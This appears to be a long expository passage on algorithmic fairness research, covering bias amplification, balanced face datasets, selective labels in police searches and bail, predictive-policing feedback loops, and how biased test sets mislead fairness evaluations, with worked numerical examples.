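Making as few mistakes as possible can lead a classifier to amplify a skew. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* for a simple case in which positives and negatives each follow a bell curve. If the curves overlap heavily, the features are little help in telling the classes apart, and the best guess is usually the more common class. The best possible classifier therefore predicts that class more often than it occurs.

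Their result is about classes, but it also applies within each group if the classifier can recognise the groups. The table applies their formula to group A, with a base rate of 75%, and group B, with a base rate of 25%. The distance between the average positive and the average negative is in standard deviations.

| Distance between classes | Predicted positive, group A | Predicted positive, group B | Behaviour gap (points) |
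|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.2% | 24.8% | 50.4 |
| 2 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 57.2 |
| 1 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 78.0 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 97.6 |

The behaviour gap is almost the same as the 50-point base-rate gap when the classes are easy to separate, but it nearly doubles when they are hard to separate. Any change to these predictions that reduces the amplification also reduces accuracy. If both base rates are 50%, the formula gives no amplification at any distance, which agrees with the controlled study.

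Leino and colleagues also describe a kind of amplification that more data would remove. A linear classifier trained on a small dataset gives too much weight to weakly informative features. If more of these features point towards one class than the other, the classifier over-predicts that class even when the two classes are equally common. Discarding examples to balance a dataset could therefore introduce this amplification, because it makes the training set smaller.

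Some skews have almost no effect. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of its examples. They trained networks on these images and tested them on images with every combination of digit and colour in equal numbers. A network trained to recognise the digit was right 50% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on unbiased data. The same skew did no harm to a network trained to recognise the colour, which was right 99.97% of the time. The researchers call the first bias "malignant" and the second "benign", and argue that a bias is malignant when the misleading feature is easier to learn than the correct one.

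A 2026 proof makes the condition more precise for the start of training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network can use a correct signal of strength β_c or a misleading one of strength β_s. The misleading signal gives the right answer for a share α of the training examples. For the remaining examples, the network at first gets worse if

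β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

With α at 0.8, the misleading signal has to be at least 1.67 times as strong as the correct one. With α at 0.5, the left side is zero and the condition never holds. Balancing works here because there is only one misleading signal and the researchers know what it is. The same is true of an experiment with coloured digits in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026), where balancing helped more when the original bias was stronger.

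Longer training can reduce the harm even if the data stay the same. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a network trained on a large majority and a small minority can spend most of its training fitting the majority. They measured how much more training networks needed to reach 90% accuracy on the minority's training examples after reaching it on the whole training set. On the Adult dataset, high-income women made up 3% of the training data, and the network needed about five times as much training in total. In an image task where one class was cut to 1% of its original pictures, the extra training ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest. A developer who stops when overall accuracy looks good may stop before the network has learned much about the minority. These figures are for training examples,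 so they do not show that longer training would help equally with new cases.

Longer training can also increase bias amplification. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines amplification in terms of performance, as the gap in error between groups under one shared model divided by the gap when each group has its own model. In the paper's mathematical model, this ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and there is no misleading feature. The ratio generally grows with training time for models with more parameters than training examples, and generally falls for smaller models.

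The shared model can also narrow the gap. The same researchers trained a network on red and green digits after corrupting the labels of 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The shared network had a much smaller gap in error than separate networks did, because it could apply what it learned from the better-labelled red digits to the green ones. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found that changing an image generator's settings for producing pictures could raise or lower amplification without any retraining.

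### A balanced set of faces

Balancing had a much larger effect in a study of software that classifies faces as male or female. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined pictures from two existing datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, and added others to fill gaps. They aimed for equal numbers of pictures in 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They then trained the same kind of network separately on UTKFace, FairFace and the new dataset, BalancedFace.

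Gender is the label, and race is the sensitive attribute. The first two columns of figures below give true positive rates, the shares of black women and black men whom the network classified correctly. The last two, calculated from the published rates, give the share of faces that the network would classify as women if each racial group had as many women as men.

| Training data | Black women, correct | Black men, correct | Black faces classified as women | East Asian faces classified as women |
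|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.550 | 0.925 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| FairFace | 0.650 | 0.758 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| BalancedFace | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The network trained on UTKFace classified too many black people as men, so it was accurate for black men but barely better than chance for black women. With BalancedFace, the difference between the two true positive rates fell from 37.5 percentage points to 1.4, and most of that reduction had already occurred with FairFace. Behaviour bias also fell, as the gap between black and East Asian faces in the share classified as women shrank from 28 points to 4.

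But the network did not become better at recognising the gender of black people. The average of the two true positive rates was 0.738 with UTKFace and 0.728 with BalancedFace. The network made about as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly between women and men. Across all five racial groups in the study, the average fell from 0.785 to 0.761.

The evidence that balance caused these changes is limited. Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset separately into training and test pictures, so they tested the networks on different faces. Some of the change could come from easier or harder test pictures. They also describe the training inconsistently. They mention only a standard method when describing the experiment, but in the conclusion they credit adversarial training and a penalty on unequal true positive rates. If they used those for BalancedFace, the changes cannot be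 attributed entirely to the data.

Even if balance was the cause, this result is compatible with the one from 2018. Bahiru and colleagues counted final decisions, whereas Wang and colleagues tested how much could be inferred from the raw scores. A network could classify equal shares of each racial group as women and still produce scores from which an attacker could guess race, but nobody ran that test on BalancedFace.

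Results can also vary from one balanced dataset to another. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) examined racial bias in networks that compress photographs of faces. Training on one racially balanced dataset reduced the bias at some levels of compression, but training on FairFace, which is also racially balanced, did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. One suggested reason is that the faces in FairFace are turned at more varied angles, which balancing by race does not control.

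## Police searches: more biased data can produce a more lenient classifier

In most of the cases so far, every person in the data had a label, right or wrong. Police have labels only for the people they search, because nobody records what everyone else was carrying. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019, revised 2020), the economists Rambachan and Roth showed that, as a result, a model trained on search results can be more lenient towards Black pedestrians the more biased officers are against them. The effect depends on what the model learns to predict, and on whether officers can tell who is more likely to be carrying contraband.

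### Selective labels

Researchers call labels selective when a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if a judge releases that defendant. Similarly, a bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from diagnostic testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing. Selective labels are a form of selection bias, because the people with labels are rarely representative of those without labels.

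In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer judges how likely a pedestrian is to be carrying contraband, such as a weapon or drugs, and searches them if that chance exceeds a threshold. A biased officer has a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. Officers also notice things they don't record, such as how nervous someone seems. The developer has only the recorded features, including race, and the results of the searches.

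There is evidence that thresholds in New York differed in this way. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) fitted a similar model to 2.7 million pedestrian stops between 2008 and 2012. Within the same precinct, officers had consistently lower thresholds for frisking Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white pedestrians. For stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, the estimated threshold for stopping someone was about 6% for white, 2% for Hispanic and 1% for Black pedestrians. These estimates assume that officers decide by comparing risk with a threshold.

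### Why a lower threshold lowers the predicted risk

Black pedestrians who look identical in the records still differ in the risk that an officer sees, because the officer has information the records lack. If officers search everyone whose risk is above a threshold t, the hit rate (the share of searches that find contraband) is the average risk of the people above t.

Now suppose officers become more biased and lower the threshold. Everyone they newly search has a risk of at most t, so these people are less risky than everyone the officers were already searching. The new hit rate is

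new hit rate = (1 − w) × old hit rate + w × average risk of the newly searched,

where w is the newly searched people's share of all searches. Adding people with a below-average risk must lower the average. A model trained on the searches learns this lower hit rate, so it rates Black pedestrians with these features as less risky than before. Its estimate for white pedestrians stays the same, because nothing about their searches has changed.

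For example, suppose 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians have the same recorded features. In each group, 20 people seem very suspicious to an officer and each have a 50% chance of carrying contraband, 30 seem somewhat suspicious and have a 20% chance, and 50 seem unremarkable and have a 2% chance. The true average is 17% in both groups. Officers' threshold for searching white pedestrians is 25%, so they search only the 20 most suspicious and find contraband on 10. The table shows what happens to the 100 Black pedestrians at three thresholds, and what three kinds of model would predict for them.

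| Threshold for Black pedestrians | Searched | Found with contraband | Model of contraband, trained on searches only | Model of who gets searched | Model of contraband, counting unsearched people as carrying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no bias) | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 15% | 50 | 16 | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 17% | 100% | 17% |

The first row also gives the predictions for white pedestrians. When a model is trained on searches only, bias lowers the prediction for Black pedestrians from 50% to 32% or 17%, but the prediction for white pedestrians stays at 50%. If the police department searched everyone with a predicted chance above 40%, it would search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

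In this example, the model overestimates everyone's risk when officers are unbiased, because they search the people who seem most suspicious. Bias makes officers less selective about which Black pedestrians they search, so the sample becomes more typical of the group and the estimate of the group's risk falls towards the true 17%, not below it. The remaining error is in the estimate for white pedestrians.

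### Why some models inherit the bias

The values in the last two columns of the table move in the opposite direction. A model trained to predict who gets searched learns the officers' decisions, including their lower threshold for searching Black pedestrians, so its score for this group rises with every increase in bias.

A model of contraband can also inherit the officers' bias if the developer fills in the missing labels by counting unsearched people as carrying nothing. Officers find more contraband in a group when they search more of it, and contraband on people they don't search is recorded as absent. In the example, officers with a threshold of 1% for Black pedestrians find all 17 carriers among them, but only 10 of the 17 among white pedestrians. The model would then rate Black pedestrians as 1.7 times as risky, although the two groups carry contraband equally often. The number of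 people from each group and the officers' bias are the same for all three models, which differ only in the choice of label.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated these results with New York's stop-and-frisk records, which cover millions of stops but far fewer searches. The real records reflect only one level of bias, so the researchers simulated searches with different levels of bias against Black pedestrians and trained models on each. As bias increased, models trained to predict contraband using only searched people became more lenient towards Black pedestrians. Models trained to predict searches, and models that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, became harsher towards them. The simulation assumes that officers follow the threshold rule, so it can show that the effects appear in realistic data, but not that real officers follow the rule.

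### Hiring, and models without race

The same reasoning applies to hiring, except that bias raises the bar for selection instead of lowering it. A biased employer sets a higher bar for women, so the women it hires are better on average than the men it hires with the same recorded qualifications. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply with identical CVs, and in each group 20 have a 90% chance of doing well, 30 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 30% chance. If the interviewer can tell how likely each applicant is to do well, and the bar is 50% for men and 70% for women, the employer hires 50 men, of whom 36 do well, and 20 women, of whom 18 do well. A model trained on employees' performance would then give a woman with this CV a 90% chance of doing well and a man a 72% chance. A model trained on hiring decisions would give the woman a 20% chance of being hired and the man a 50% chance.

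In the hiring example, the reversal makes the model less accurate about women, the group that suffered the bias. The true success rate is 51% for both sexes, so the model overestimates women more than men. In the police example, the model was more accurate about the group that suffered the bias. The results differ because biased officers search too many people from the group they are biased against, while biased employers hire too few.

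If the developer withholds race from the police model, part of the reversal remains. With a threshold of 15% for Black pedestrians, officers search 70 of the 200 people in the example and find contraband on 26, so the model predicts 37% for everyone with those features, compared with 50% without bias. White pedestrians benefit from the lower estimate too. But if a recorded feature such as neighbourhood is a proxy for race, the benefit is unequal. The model would predict 34% in a neighbourhood where three quarters of these pedestrians are Black, and 42% in one where three quarters are white.

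### Can officers tell who is riskier?

The reversal occurs only if newly searched people are less risky than those officers already search. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, found that this condition did not hold for highway troopers in Texas. They compared troopers who stopped speeding drivers at similar places and times. Some troopers almost never searched anyone, while others searched 3% or more of the drivers they stopped. Troopers who searched twice as large a share of the drivers they stopped also found contraband on about twice as large a share, so their hit rates were no lower. The troopers apparently couldn't tell which of the drivers they might search were more likely to be carrying contraband.

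If that is right, extra searches of Black drivers leave their hit rate unchanged, so a model trained only on searches neither inherits the bias nor shows the reversal as bias rises. A model that predicts who will be searched still inherits all of the bias, and one that counts unsearched drivers as carrying nothing still rates the more heavily searched group as riskier. The warning about labels is therefore more robust than the reversal.

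*Using Shifts in Deployment and Operations to Test for Racial Bias* (MacDonald and Fagan, 2019) provides weaker evidence of the same pattern in New York. In 2007, the police designated areas of Brooklyn and Queens as "impact zones", sent extra officers there, mostly recent academy graduates, and encouraged them to stop more people. The share of stopped people whom officers frisked rose from 54% to 61% for Black pedestrians and from 52% to 62% for Hispanic pedestrians, after adjusting for the circumstances of the stops. Hit rates did not change materially compared with the rest of the city. However, only about 1% of frisks and searches of Black pedestrians found a weapon, so a moderate change would be hard to detect.

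The reversal also depends on officers knowing something that the data leave out. If the records included how suspicious each person seemed, a model could learn the 50%, 20% and 2% chances separately. Lowering the search threshold would then add examples of less suspicious people without changing the model's estimates for people officers were already searching.

Rambachan and Roth also represent bias as a fixed taste for discrimination, which lowers the search threshold equally for all Black pedestrians. In practice, bias may be stronger against some Black pedestrians than others, for instance young men in particular clothes. If officers already search that subgroup on almost no evidence, its low hit rate reduces the average for the whole group. If officers then became more biased and started searching other Black pedestrians with a moderate risk, the group's hit rate could rise.

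### More lenient does not mean fair

The theorem compares two models of the same group, one trained on data from more biased officers and the other on data from less biased ones. It doesn't imply that either model treats Black and white people equally. Groups can have different distributions of risk, so a group searched at a lower risk threshold can still have the higher hit rate. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) reports such a case among drivers in Raleigh, North Carolina. The estimated search threshold was 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, but searches of Black drivers found contraband more often because more of them had a very high estimated risk. A model trained on those hit rates could rate Black drivers as riskier despite the bias in the searches.

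Bail decisions allow a more direct check. By the same argument, if judges are stricter with Black defendants, the Black defendants they release should be lower-risk than released white defendants with the same features, and a model trained on released defendants should underestimate the risk of Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues built such a model for New York City, using 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013 and leaving out race. The cases had been assigned almost at random to 268 judges, so the outcomes for a judge who released almost everyone show how nearly all defendants would behave if released. The researchers could therefore extrapolate from the more lenient judges to estimate how the defendants detained by other judges would have behaved.

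The model recommended release less often for Black defendants than for white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. The gap was 7.9 percentage points, about three quarters of the total 10.4-point gap in recommended release rates. Any reversal was therefore too weak to make the model neutral. Measuring the gap only among released defendants would have understated it by 1.2 points.

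In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) corrected a simpler model's training for the missing defendants. This reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. In these data, most of the gap came from proxies among the features, and much less came from selective labels. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction than white defendants with the same chance of misconduct, and the model treated such a conviction as a sign of risk.

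Rambachan and Roth also assume that a search records the outcome correctly. This is more plausible for contraband than for rearrest, which depends on where police patrol. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding neighbourhood to a model of arrests can make it worse at predicting actual offending. The reversal does not prevent such errors.

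### Fairness adjustments on selected data

Kallus and Zhou reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018). They proved that, under certain conditions, a classifier adjusted to have equal error rates across groups still disadvantages the group that the original decisions disadvantaged. This happens because developers can equalise error rates only among people with recorded outcomes.

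In a simple lending example, each of two groups contains 100 good borrowers, 50 with a credit score of 0.8 and 50 with a score of 0.5. In the past, a bank lent to all of these borrowers in group A but only to the 50 with high scores in group B. A developer now wants a rule that approves half the good borrowers in each group. In group A, the rule can approve everyone with a score of 0.8. In group B, all the good borrowers on record have a score of 0.8, so the developer approves a random half of applicants with that score. The true positive rate in the records is 50% for both groups, but among all good borrowers, the rule approves 50 in group A and only 25 in group B.

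The two results are compatible because they concern different steps. Rambachan and Roth examine how biased selection changes predictions for people with the same recorded features, while Kallus and Zhou examine whether an adjustment that looks fair in the selected data is fair for everyone. A model could favour a group through bias reversal, and an adjustment based on the same data could then put that group at a disadvantage.

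Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove more generally that a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't guarantee a gap of zero in the whole population. Checking only accepted people can't reveal a gap in equal opportunity. If a bank looks only at good borrowers it has accepted, its true positive rate is 100% for every group, however many good borrowers it has turned away.

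Predicting the missing labels helps only if the predictions are good for rejected people. For the gap between groups in the share able to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (rejection rate × prediction error in group A) − (rejection rate × prediction error in group B),

where the prediction error is the average overestimate among rejected applicants. If a bank rejects 60% of group A and 20% of group B, and overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points among rejected applicants in both, the measured gap is wrong by 6 − 2 = 4 points. Equal prediction errors can therefore still distort a comparison between groups.

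### When the model's decisions become training data

So far the officers' decisions have shaped the model. Once police use a model to choose whom to search, its decisions also determine which labels go into the next training set.

In the earlier example with a threshold of 15% for Black pedestrians, the model predicted 50% for white and 32% for Black pedestrians. If the department searches only the group with the higher prediction, it searches all 100 white pedestrians and finds contraband on 17. After retraining on these searches, the model predicts 17% for white pedestrians but still 32% for Black pedestrians, because it has no new results for them. The department then switches to searching Black pedestrians. The leniency therefore lasts only one round, and correcting the estimate for Black pedestrians takes another round of searches. An overestimate gets corrected because it leads to searches,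 but an underestimate can persist because the department doesn't search the people whose results would correct it. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore propose a method that encourages some exploratory decisions.

Feedback is more damaging when the data record only the amount of crime that police find. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a single patrol that goes to one of two areas each day. The chance of going to an area equals its share of all the crimes discovered so far. If a visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in the first area and 11% in the second, the patrol eventually goes to the second area every time. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the initial records and on luck, so the police never learn that the areas are alike.

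This happens because an area without patrols adds no crimes to the data, much as an unsearched pedestrian was counted as carrying nothing. Dividing the number of crimes by the number of visits would recover the 10% and 11% if patrols discover crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues make a similar correction by discarding records. If police go to an area 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations based on drug use in Oakland, California, the uncorrected model sent every patrol to one of two areas, whereas allocating patrols by crime rate would have sent 57% there. With the correction, the share approached 57%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

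A model can also supply labels directly. When a fraud model blocks an application for a bank account, the bank never finds out whether it was fraudulent, and a common practice is to label it as fraud when training the next model. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) simulated this over four rounds of training and testing, using applications to a large bank. The developers would have believed that their model wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants, but by the last round the true figure for older applicants was about 30%. The gap between age groups also widened, and it tended to widen even when the researchers set separate thresholds to equalise the false positive rates, which they had to do using the same faulty labels.

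Such loops do not always run away. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse a dataset that grows in each round by m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the current model. If a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, then its bias never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

δ × (m + k) / m.

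With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is 2δ, and it rises to 10δ if people supply only a tenth of the new labels. The value of δ depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of ambiguous hospital photographs are nurses and one third are doctors. A model that always picks the more likely answer labels them all as nurses, which makes the next training set more skewed. If the model instead labels a random two thirds as nurses, it makes more mistakes but preserves the original proportions. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the loop stayed stable for a standard set of object photographs but significantly amplified gender bias for the activity photographs in imSitu.

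## Student records tested against unbiased labels: what a biased test set hides

Developers usually test a model on records from the same source as its training data, so both sets are likely to share faults. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) measured how misleading such tests can be. They took student records in which both sexes passed at nearly the same rate, treated these records as correct, and added one known bias at a time. They then tested each model on both the original and the biased records. Label bias did the most harm. Some forms of selection bias changed how much the models relied on a student's sex but barely changed their errors, unless the researchers also removed the features that best predicted the results.

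### Four ways of adding bias

The Student dataset covers 649 pupils who took Portuguese at two secondary schools in Portugal. About 81% of the boys and 87% of the girls passed. The other two datasets are the social science and technology courses from the OULAD data. They count a withdrawal as a failure, so just under half of the students passed, and men's pass rate was less than three percentage points below women's. Males are therefore the disadvantaged group in all three datasets. They make up 41% of Student, 12% of the social science course and 82% of the technology course.

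The design follows Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), who assume in *How to be fair?* that a fair world exists but that people see it only through faulty records. On this assumption, a good model predicts what would happen in the fair world, even if its predictions disagree with the records.

Legast and colleagues modelled label bias as a penalty on the scores behind the labels:

recorded score = true score − β × half the range of scores + random noise.

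β sets the size of the penalty, which applies only to the disadvantaged group. If grades run from 0 to 20, a β of 0.2 lowers every boy's grade by two marks, as might happen if a teacher marked boys' essays more harshly. A boy who deserved 11 would get 9 and fail, while a boy who deserved 16 would still pass. In the earlier injection study, any positive label in the group was equally likely to flip.

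The other three biases are forms of selection bias:

- Random selection removes members of the disadvantaged group at random, as when a school loses half of its boys' files in a computer failure.
- Self-selection removes mostly the group's low scorers. For example, women with weaker qualifications may be less likely than similar men to apply for a job in a male-dominated field.
- Malicious selection removes members of the disadvantaged group who passed and members of the other group who failed. Someone who wanted to prove that boys do badly at school might choose examples this way.

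The missing people here have no record at all, whereas in the police data, which has selective labels, everyone has a record but only some people have a known outcome.

The main results come from random forests. All the models received sex as an input, except where the researchers removed it as a remedy.

### Label bias

Label bias greatly reduced accuracy, widened the gaps between the sexes and made the models treat similar students less alike. But in the social science course, overall accuracy hardly changed because the penalty affected only the men, who were 12% of the students, so the damage appeared only when the researchers compared the men with the women. This agrees with the findings of Ceccon and colleagues, although the two studies put wrong labels in different places.

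### More reliance on sex, but almost the same errors

Selection bias had much less effect on errors. To find out why, Legast and colleagues made a version of each OULAD course's data that was harder to predict from. The full version has 17 features, including counts of assessments, logins and visits to course pages. The harder version has only nine, such as region, age, earlier education and sex. They measured how much the forest relied on sex by the share of its trees that used it at least once.

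| Bias added to the OULAD data | Trees using sex | Errors with all 17 features | Errors with nine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Fewer as the groups became less equal in size | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Self-selection | Changed more than with random selection | Almost unchanged | Less fair |
| Malicious selection | Changed most | Almost unchanged, except at extreme levels | Less fair |

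The middle column of the last two rows shows the study's most important result on how the three kinds of bias are related. A skew in the data changed the models' behaviour, meaning how much they relied on group membership, with little change in their performance or in the gap in predicted pass rates. With weaker features, the reliance on sex led to unfair errors.

A theorem by Favier and colleagues helps to explain this. If a student's chance of being left out depends only on sex and result, then among students of one sex with the same features,

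odds of a pass in the data = true odds × (share of passes kept ÷ share of failures kept).

Suppose malicious selection removes three quarters of the men who passed and three quarters of the women who failed. This divides men's odds of passing by four and multiplies women's by four. The table shows the chance of passing that a model would learn for men and women whose true chance is the same.

| True chance of passing | Learned for men | Learned for women |
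|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 60% | 27% | 86% |
| 40% | 14% | 73% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 8% |

A model has to use sex to learn any of these differences. But with a threshold of one half, sex changes the prediction only in the two middle rows, where the model passes the women and fails the men. Good features put most students near the top or bottom of the table, while weak features leave many in the middle.

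By the same formula, random selection has little effect because it removes passes and failures at the same rate, which leaves the odds unchanged. Label bias can do more harm, as in the injection study. If three quarters of men's passes were randomly relabelled as failures, even a 98% chance of passing would appear to be about 25%.

Self-selection doesn't fit the formula exactly, because it depends on scores as well as results. It also pushes predictions the other way, because once the weakest men are missing, the remaining men look better than men in general. A model that relies on sex will therefore tend to over-predict passes for men, as happened with women in the example of the biased employer. With nine features, self-selection widened the gap between the sexes most in the social science course, where men were a small minority.

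Small datasets offered less protection against selection bias. Self-selection made the models less fair on Student, even when they used all its features. Malicious selection had little effect there up to a certain level, and more beyond it. Random selection also had a slightly larger effect on Student. In Legast and colleagues' figures, removing boys raises the overall pass rate from 85% to 87%, although they suggest that it falls. The smaller training set may also matter, because they found that a model with less data predicts the more common result more often.

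These measurements are imprecise for the Student dataset. The researchers divided the data into five parts for the selection experiments, so each test set had only about ten boys who failed. Changing one prediction for these boys moves their false positive rate by about ten percentage points. The evidence from the OULAD courses, each with more than 7,000 students, is much stronger.

### What counting trees leaves out

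The share of trees that use sex is a crude measure of how much the trees rely on it. Each tree in this study had up to six levels of questions, and so up to 63 questions. A tree counts in full even if only one of its questions is about sex and that question is near the bottom, where it affects few students. The question may not change any predictions. If it separates students with a 90% chance of passing from students with an 80% chance, the tree predicts a pass for both groups.

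The count can also change for reasons unrelated to unfair treatment. When few men remain in the data, a question about sex separates only a few students from the rest, so trees are less likely to use it. That could explain why random selection lowered the count. Random forests also usually consider only a random subset of the features at each question. With nine features instead of 17, sex will be among the candidates more often, which may account for some of the extra reliance on it in the harder datasets. Comparing levels of bias on the same dataset avoids this problem.

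The count also leaves out proxies. A forest without sex as an input scores zero, no matter how well its other features predict a student's sex. A more direct test would change each test student's recorded sex and count how many predictions change, but this would also miss proxies. The main result doesn't depend on the count alone, because the unequal errors with nine features also suggest that the models had learned to use sex.

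### Leaving a group out

A model trained only on women can't learn a separate rule for men. In the harder OULAD datasets, when self-selection had removed every man from the training data, models were overall at least as fair and accurate as those trained on the original data. Removing the men from data with malicious selection brought the gaps between the sexes close to zero in every dataset. With all 17 features, accuracy also stayed close to its original level except when the bias was extreme, even though the technology course had only about 1,300 women to begin with.

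This supports Ceccon and colleagues' suggestion that developers should save scarce, high-quality data about a group for testing. But this approach worked for the student records because men and women with similar features had similar chances of passing, and it failed for women in the Adult data.

A model can also show a small gap between men and women while making the same mistake about both. After malicious selection, the remaining women include too few who failed. In the example above, a model trained on them would predict a pass for any student whose true chance of passing is above 20%. It would treat men and women alike, wrongly predicting a pass for many of both. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the boys from Student, and it could also fall in the harder OULAD datasets.

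### How biased test data distort the results

Legast and colleagues compared five measures on fair and biased versions of the same test sets. Two were accuracy and the gap in positive-prediction rates. A third, the equalized-odds gap, is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Balanced conditioned consistency checks whether each person gets the same prediction as the five most similar people. The generalized entropy index measures how unevenly a model's mistakes favour or harm individuals.

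Label bias distorted accuracy, the equalized-odds gap and the entropy index, all of which compare predictions with labels. It did not affect the other two metrics, which use only predictions. Selection bias distorted all five metrics because it changed who was in the test set, though its largest distortions were smaller than those from label bias.

Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men deserve to pass, but the records wrongly show 20 of the 50 deserving men as failing. Model A reproduces the records exactly, while Model B predicts the result each student deserves.

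| Measure | A, tested on records | B, tested on records | A, tested on true results | B, tested on true results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Equalized-odds gap (points) | 0 | 29 | 40 | 0 |
| Gap in predicted pass rates (points) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

When tested against the records, B seems to have wrongly passed 20 of the 70 men who failed, which gives it a false positive rate of 29% for men and 0% for women. An auditor who relied on accuracy and equalized odds would choose A, which fails 20 men who deserve to pass. Only the gap between men's and women's predicted pass rates is the same in both tests.

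Legast and colleagues found the same reversal when they added label bias to the technology course data and compared eight bias mitigation methods, which aim to make a model fairer by changing its data, training or predictions. The two methods that did best on the fair test set looked poor on the biased one. Both were versions of the reject option classifier, which changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other group. Three other methods looked good on the biased test set but were much less accurate on the fair one.

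*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from segmentation models, which outline regions of an image. When the researchers increased the label bias in CelebA, a collection of face images, from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups in how well the model's outlines overlapped with the faulty labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points. Measured against clean labels, the gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

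Selection bias in a test set can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are active online. Active students have an 80% chance of passing and the others a 20% chance. A model predicts a pass for every active student, and so for half of each sex. Suppose the test set then loses, at random, half of the men who passed and half of the women who failed. Only 40% of the remaining men are active, compared with 60% of the remaining women, so the model's predicted pass rates now differ by 20 percentage points.

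Closing that gap would mean treating men and women differently even when they have the same chances. Two methods that aimed for equal pass rates did roughly this. After malicious selection in the technology course, they made the gap look smaller on the biased test set by creating a bias against women. In the example, the true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 20% for both sexes because records were removed at random within each combination of sex and result. This may be why selection bias distorted the equalized-odds gap less than some other measures.

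The table summarises how five of the eight methods performed on fair test data.

| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing: gives training examples weights that equalise pass rates | Helped | Close to the original model | Close to the original model |
| Massaging: changes borderline training labels to equalise pass rates | Helped | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
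| Removing sex from the inputs | Helped | Close to the original model | Close to the original model |
| Reject option: changes uncertain predictions to equalise pass rates | Close to the original model | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Changing predictions to equalise error rates | Little or no help | Little or no help | Little or no help |

These are overall ratings and leave out the highest levels of bias. Removing the sex attribute, for example, reduced accuracy in the technology course, where label bias affected the 82% of students who were men. Massaging and the reject option did badly after self-selection partly because they can only raise the disadvantaged group's results, which were already too high.

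### Are the original records fair?

Legast and colleagues' fair tests are only as reliable as the original records. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) defend treating the exam results in Student as fair because every pupil had a chance to show what they could do, which a rejected job applicant never gets. But equal access to an exam does not guarantee unbiased marking, and near-equal pass rates do not prove that every label is right.

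Near-equal pass rates can also come from a biased sample. Women made up 18% of the students on the technology course. If weaker women were less likely to enrol than equally weak men, the original data already contain the kind of self-selection that the researchers wanted to add. There is no direct evidence of this, but it is consistent with the pass rates.

The researchers also created a second version of Student by randomly removing 117 girls who had passed, so that boys and girls pass at exactly the same rate. By their own definition, removing them is selection bias if the full dataset is fair, so the two versions can't both represent the same fair world.

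Whether the data look fair also depends on which groups are compared. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* that an ordinary model trained on Student predicted almost equal pass rates for boys and girls, but clearly different rates for pupils aged 18 or over and younger pupils. They note that older pupils have often failed before, which many people would consider a legitimate reason to predict a lower grade.

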